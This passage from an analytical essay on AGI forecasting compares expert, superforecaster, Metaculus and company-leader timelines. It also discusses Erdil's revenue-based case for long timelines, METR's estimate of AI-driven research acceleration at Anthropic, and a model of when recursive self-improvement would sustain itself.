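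People also disagree about how capable organisations are. One commenter on the AI Impacts page suggests that a machine must match a large scientific institute before it can improve itself, and must outpace all of human science, perhaps by 10 to 100 times, before it can significantly influence human life. Another denies that companies are superintelligent, arguing that outsiders can often see their mistakes and that share prices commonly jump when a company fires its chief executive. If the second commenter is right, an organisation's decisions are easier to match than one would expect from its size.

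### Current forecasts and their definitions

Some forecasts predict AGI without defining it. One is the prediction of "AGI 2027" in the *State of AI Report 2026*, an investor's yearly review. In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, Lee (2026) asks how anyone will score it.

Other forecasters are more careful. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Metaculus combines forecasts from users of its website. The AI Futures Project, known for its scenario *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gave a new estimate in October, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026).

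| Forecaster | Made in 2026 | What has to happen | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May | A commercial system outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 80% chance before 2100; median 2050 if so |
| Same survey, superforecasters | April–May | Same | 80% chance before 2100; median 2047 if so |
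| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | July | One system passes several tests, including a Turing test and Winograd schemas | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "general AI" | July | One system passes harder tests, including a two-hour Turing test and assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| Lifland and colleagues, superhuman AI researcher | November | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI | Probably 2027 |
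| Lifland and colleagues, top-expert-dominating AI | November | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Hassabis | October | A system has the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |

Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows development much. The institute's median of 2050 is also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. Without that condition, the experts' figures imply about a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), and interpolating between 2050 and 2065, their 75% date, gives a 50% chance by around 2057. These estimates are rough because they combine medians from separate questions.

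Most of these dates have been getting earlier. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that in December 2025 Hassabis thought AGI might be five to ten years away, and that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments pay attention. In late November, Inc. Russia reported that Shane Legg, another founder of DeepMind, had raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%. Legg has used "AGI" to mean an agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things people typically can. Metaculus's medians moved less. Wesney (2026), in *Futures of Intelligence*, gave them as February 2028 and July 2033 in February. By July, the nearer date had moved six months later and the further one nine months earlier.

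Few researchers seem to accept the conclusion that AGI is impossible. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October survey of 103 published AI researchers, which defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Only 3.9% thought nobody could build one, while 22.3% thought it already existed. But 52.4% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough, so they don't expect today's methods to be enough. The survey was small and conducted online.

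None of these forecasts explicitly models collective cognition. The Forecasting Research Institute compares a machine with individual professionals, one occupation at a time. These include managers and editors, whose jobs are to make groups work, but the comparison doesn't cover what a whole organisation achieves. Metaculus tests a single system. Hassabis has proposed an "Einstein test", in which a system trained only on knowledge from before 1912 must derive general relativity by itself. Deriving it would be a very impressive feat of invention, but the test leaves out the years that other physicists spent testing the theory and deciding to accept it.

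Lifland and colleagues come closest, because their superhuman AI researcher has to replace a whole team. However, they extrapolate quantities such as research taste, productivity and the share of tasks that AI has automated. They have no separate quantity for how well agents pool what they know or choose which ideas to pursue.

The objection may still have influenced the panel's forecast. A panellist who thinks intelligence depends on culture will already have given a later date, so a sceptic who lowers the forecast by applying p would count the same doubt twice.

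There is also no group of forecasters whom everyone else should simply trust. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours' review of expert forecasts, finds none of them especially reliable. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with what happened over the previous 18 months. He concluded that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most, that experts had also underestimated it, and that company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

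In the institute's own survey, for example, experts expected the longest task that a model could complete 80% of the time to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR measured 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview before the survey had closed. An error of several months on this benchmark is a reason to take the panel's earlier dates seriously, but it doesn't prove that 2050 is too late, because the benchmark covers only software and the institute's definition of AGI requires success in every office job.

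### Erdil's case for a long wait

A forecaster can expect a long wait for AGI even if p is zero. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, gave a median estimate of about 20 years until AI could do all remote work, and a 30% chance that it would happen within 10.

Erdil thinks revenue is a better guide than benchmarks, because nobody knows how impressive a system must be before it can do most jobs. He estimates that people who could work from home earn about $20 trillion a year worldwide. If chip maker Nvidia's revenue had kept growing at its average rate, it would have reached that figure in seven or eight years. He expected growth to slow, as it did for internet companies, whose revenue doubled about ten times in the 1990s but, after inflation, at most twice between 2000 and 2025.

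His forecast has the growth rate falling by about 30% with each doubling of revenue. The effect is easy to calculate. Going from $160 billion to $20 trillion takes seven doublings. If the first takes a year, the total is:

| Fall in growth rate per doubling | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years for seven doublings | 7 | 10 | 15 | 26 | 127 |

Erdil writes that the exact figure of 30% doesn't matter, because any slowdown would lead to multi-decade timelines. But the table suggests the figure matters a lot, because a 10% slowdown adds only about three years.

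So far, AI companies' revenue growth has sped up. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold so far in 2026. He attributes the faster growth to Anthropic, which is growing faster than OpenAI and makes up more of the total every year. These figures aren't for Nvidia, and a boom can end suddenly, but they count against the slowdown Erdil expected.

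Erdil also assumes that AI will at first need at least as much computing power as the brains of the workers it replaces. He calculates that in 20 years, $10 trillion a year would buy about 10²⁶ operations a second, roughly ten times the total for all human brains at the central estimate of 10¹⁵ each. In early 2025, AI revenue was only about $10,000 a year per H100, close to the world's economic output per person, so AI was not yet far more productive than people.

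Some of this case depends on economy-wide processes. Revenue depends on how quickly firms reorganise their work, and Erdil thinks growth will accelerate only after AI has automated much of the economy, because the profits can then pay for more chips and data. But these claims are about how fast AI spreads, and a system that meets the Forecasting Research Institute's definition could exist for years before firms give it all their remote work. The computing argument adds up individual brains, so it isn't about groups.

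Erdil comes closest to the sceptics when he says that a researcher's job is messy and full of details that benchmarks leave out. He uses this point about tacit knowledge to argue that automating AI research won't be much easier than automating other remote work, not that a machine would have to grow up in a community.

His view affects the probability of AGI when the process isn't required. If that probability is 30% instead of 60%, a forecaster with p at 0.3 gets 22.5% instead of 44%. Raising p to about 0.7 would have the same effect.

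### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Much shorter timelines usually assume that AI will accelerate AI research. Erdil doubted that better software could do this alone, because researchers also need chips to test ideas and many improvements work only at large scale. He estimated about a 10% chance that algorithmic progress would become ten times faster within a decade while the number of chips no more than doubled.

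AI companies report rapid automation of research. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, but its own models made the ratings. In the same month, OpenAI announced an "automated research intern" that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, though people still set the priorities.

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company with access to internal data and interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

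This estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gives 1.4. Epoch AI's own index shows even less change. Its top score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, compared with the 14 a year that Epoch AI reports since September 2024.

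Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement more than they should. The forecasts of Lifland and colleagues also depend heavily on that judgement, since they call METR's report the biggest single reason they moved their dates. Less than three months earlier, the probability of an acceleration this large by November was under 4% even in their most aggressive model. Changing a forecast after such a surprise is reasonable, but a shift this big should come with wide error bars when it rests mostly on data from one company.

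An acceleration can also fade. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when it would sustain itself, meaning that AI could keep speeding up progress without any growth in chips or human researchers. Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help to find better algorithms. Slightly simplified, their condition is:

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research) × (effect of algorithms on capability) > 1

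The researchers estimate that research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year, so the return to research is ln 3/ln 3, or 1. When algorithms become e times (about 2.7 times) as efficient, the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 6.5 points. The condition therefore holds if each extra point makes research at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, more productive. They estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them.

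At 9%, the product is about 0.59. A 1% improvement in algorithms leads to more research, which eventually improves them by a further 0.59%, then 0.59²%, and so on, for a total of about 2.4%. The loop is therefore too weak to sustain itself, but it could still more than double the effect of each improvement, which is compatible with METR's finding.

The estimate could easily be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues see signs that the 9% has been rising and don't rule out crossing the threshold soon. But OpenAI has reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing faster than algorithms improve, the return to research is below 1 and the threshold is higher. With a return of 0.8, for example, it would be 19%.

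### Why tests of single systems say only part of it

Nearly all of these measures score one system on a clear task. METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which the rest of the economy needs. Narrow abilities could accelerate on their own because their results are quicker to check.

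Speeding up individuals also doesn't speed up their organisation by the same amount. Anthropic's employees estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considers such answers very weak evidence, and in a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report (2026) it had already criticised a company survey for its small sample and its framing. Even if the employees were right about their own tasks, the company would have to wait for whatever AI doesn't speed up. If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole goes faster by a factor of:

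1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If half the work becomes 12 times faster (f = 0.5, s = 12), the overall speedup is only about 1.85 times. A discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, makes the same point about programming. If half the work isn't coding and nothing can replace it, infinitely fast coding at most doubles the output.

The slow half of a research company's work probably includes much of its collective thinking, such as deciding which projects should get chips, persuading colleagues that a result is real, and noticing that two teams have found the same problem. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that METR had concluded AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own.

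Progress on individual tasks is still relevant to forecasts, because people in organisations do this work one decision at a time, and a model that can complete a month-long project has to make some of the same decisions. Better models may also need less help from a team, as the experiments with groups of agents suggested. But no trend yet measures whether agents could keep a research programme going for years without people stepping in.

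Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Its arrival would come close to such a test, because it has to be worth more to a company than a team of excellent people. If a company handed all its research to agents and its models kept improving, a sceptic would have to say which part of the human process the agents had reproduced, or accept that the research didn't need that process. Success in AI research wouldn't settle the question for law or medicine, where checking the work is slower.
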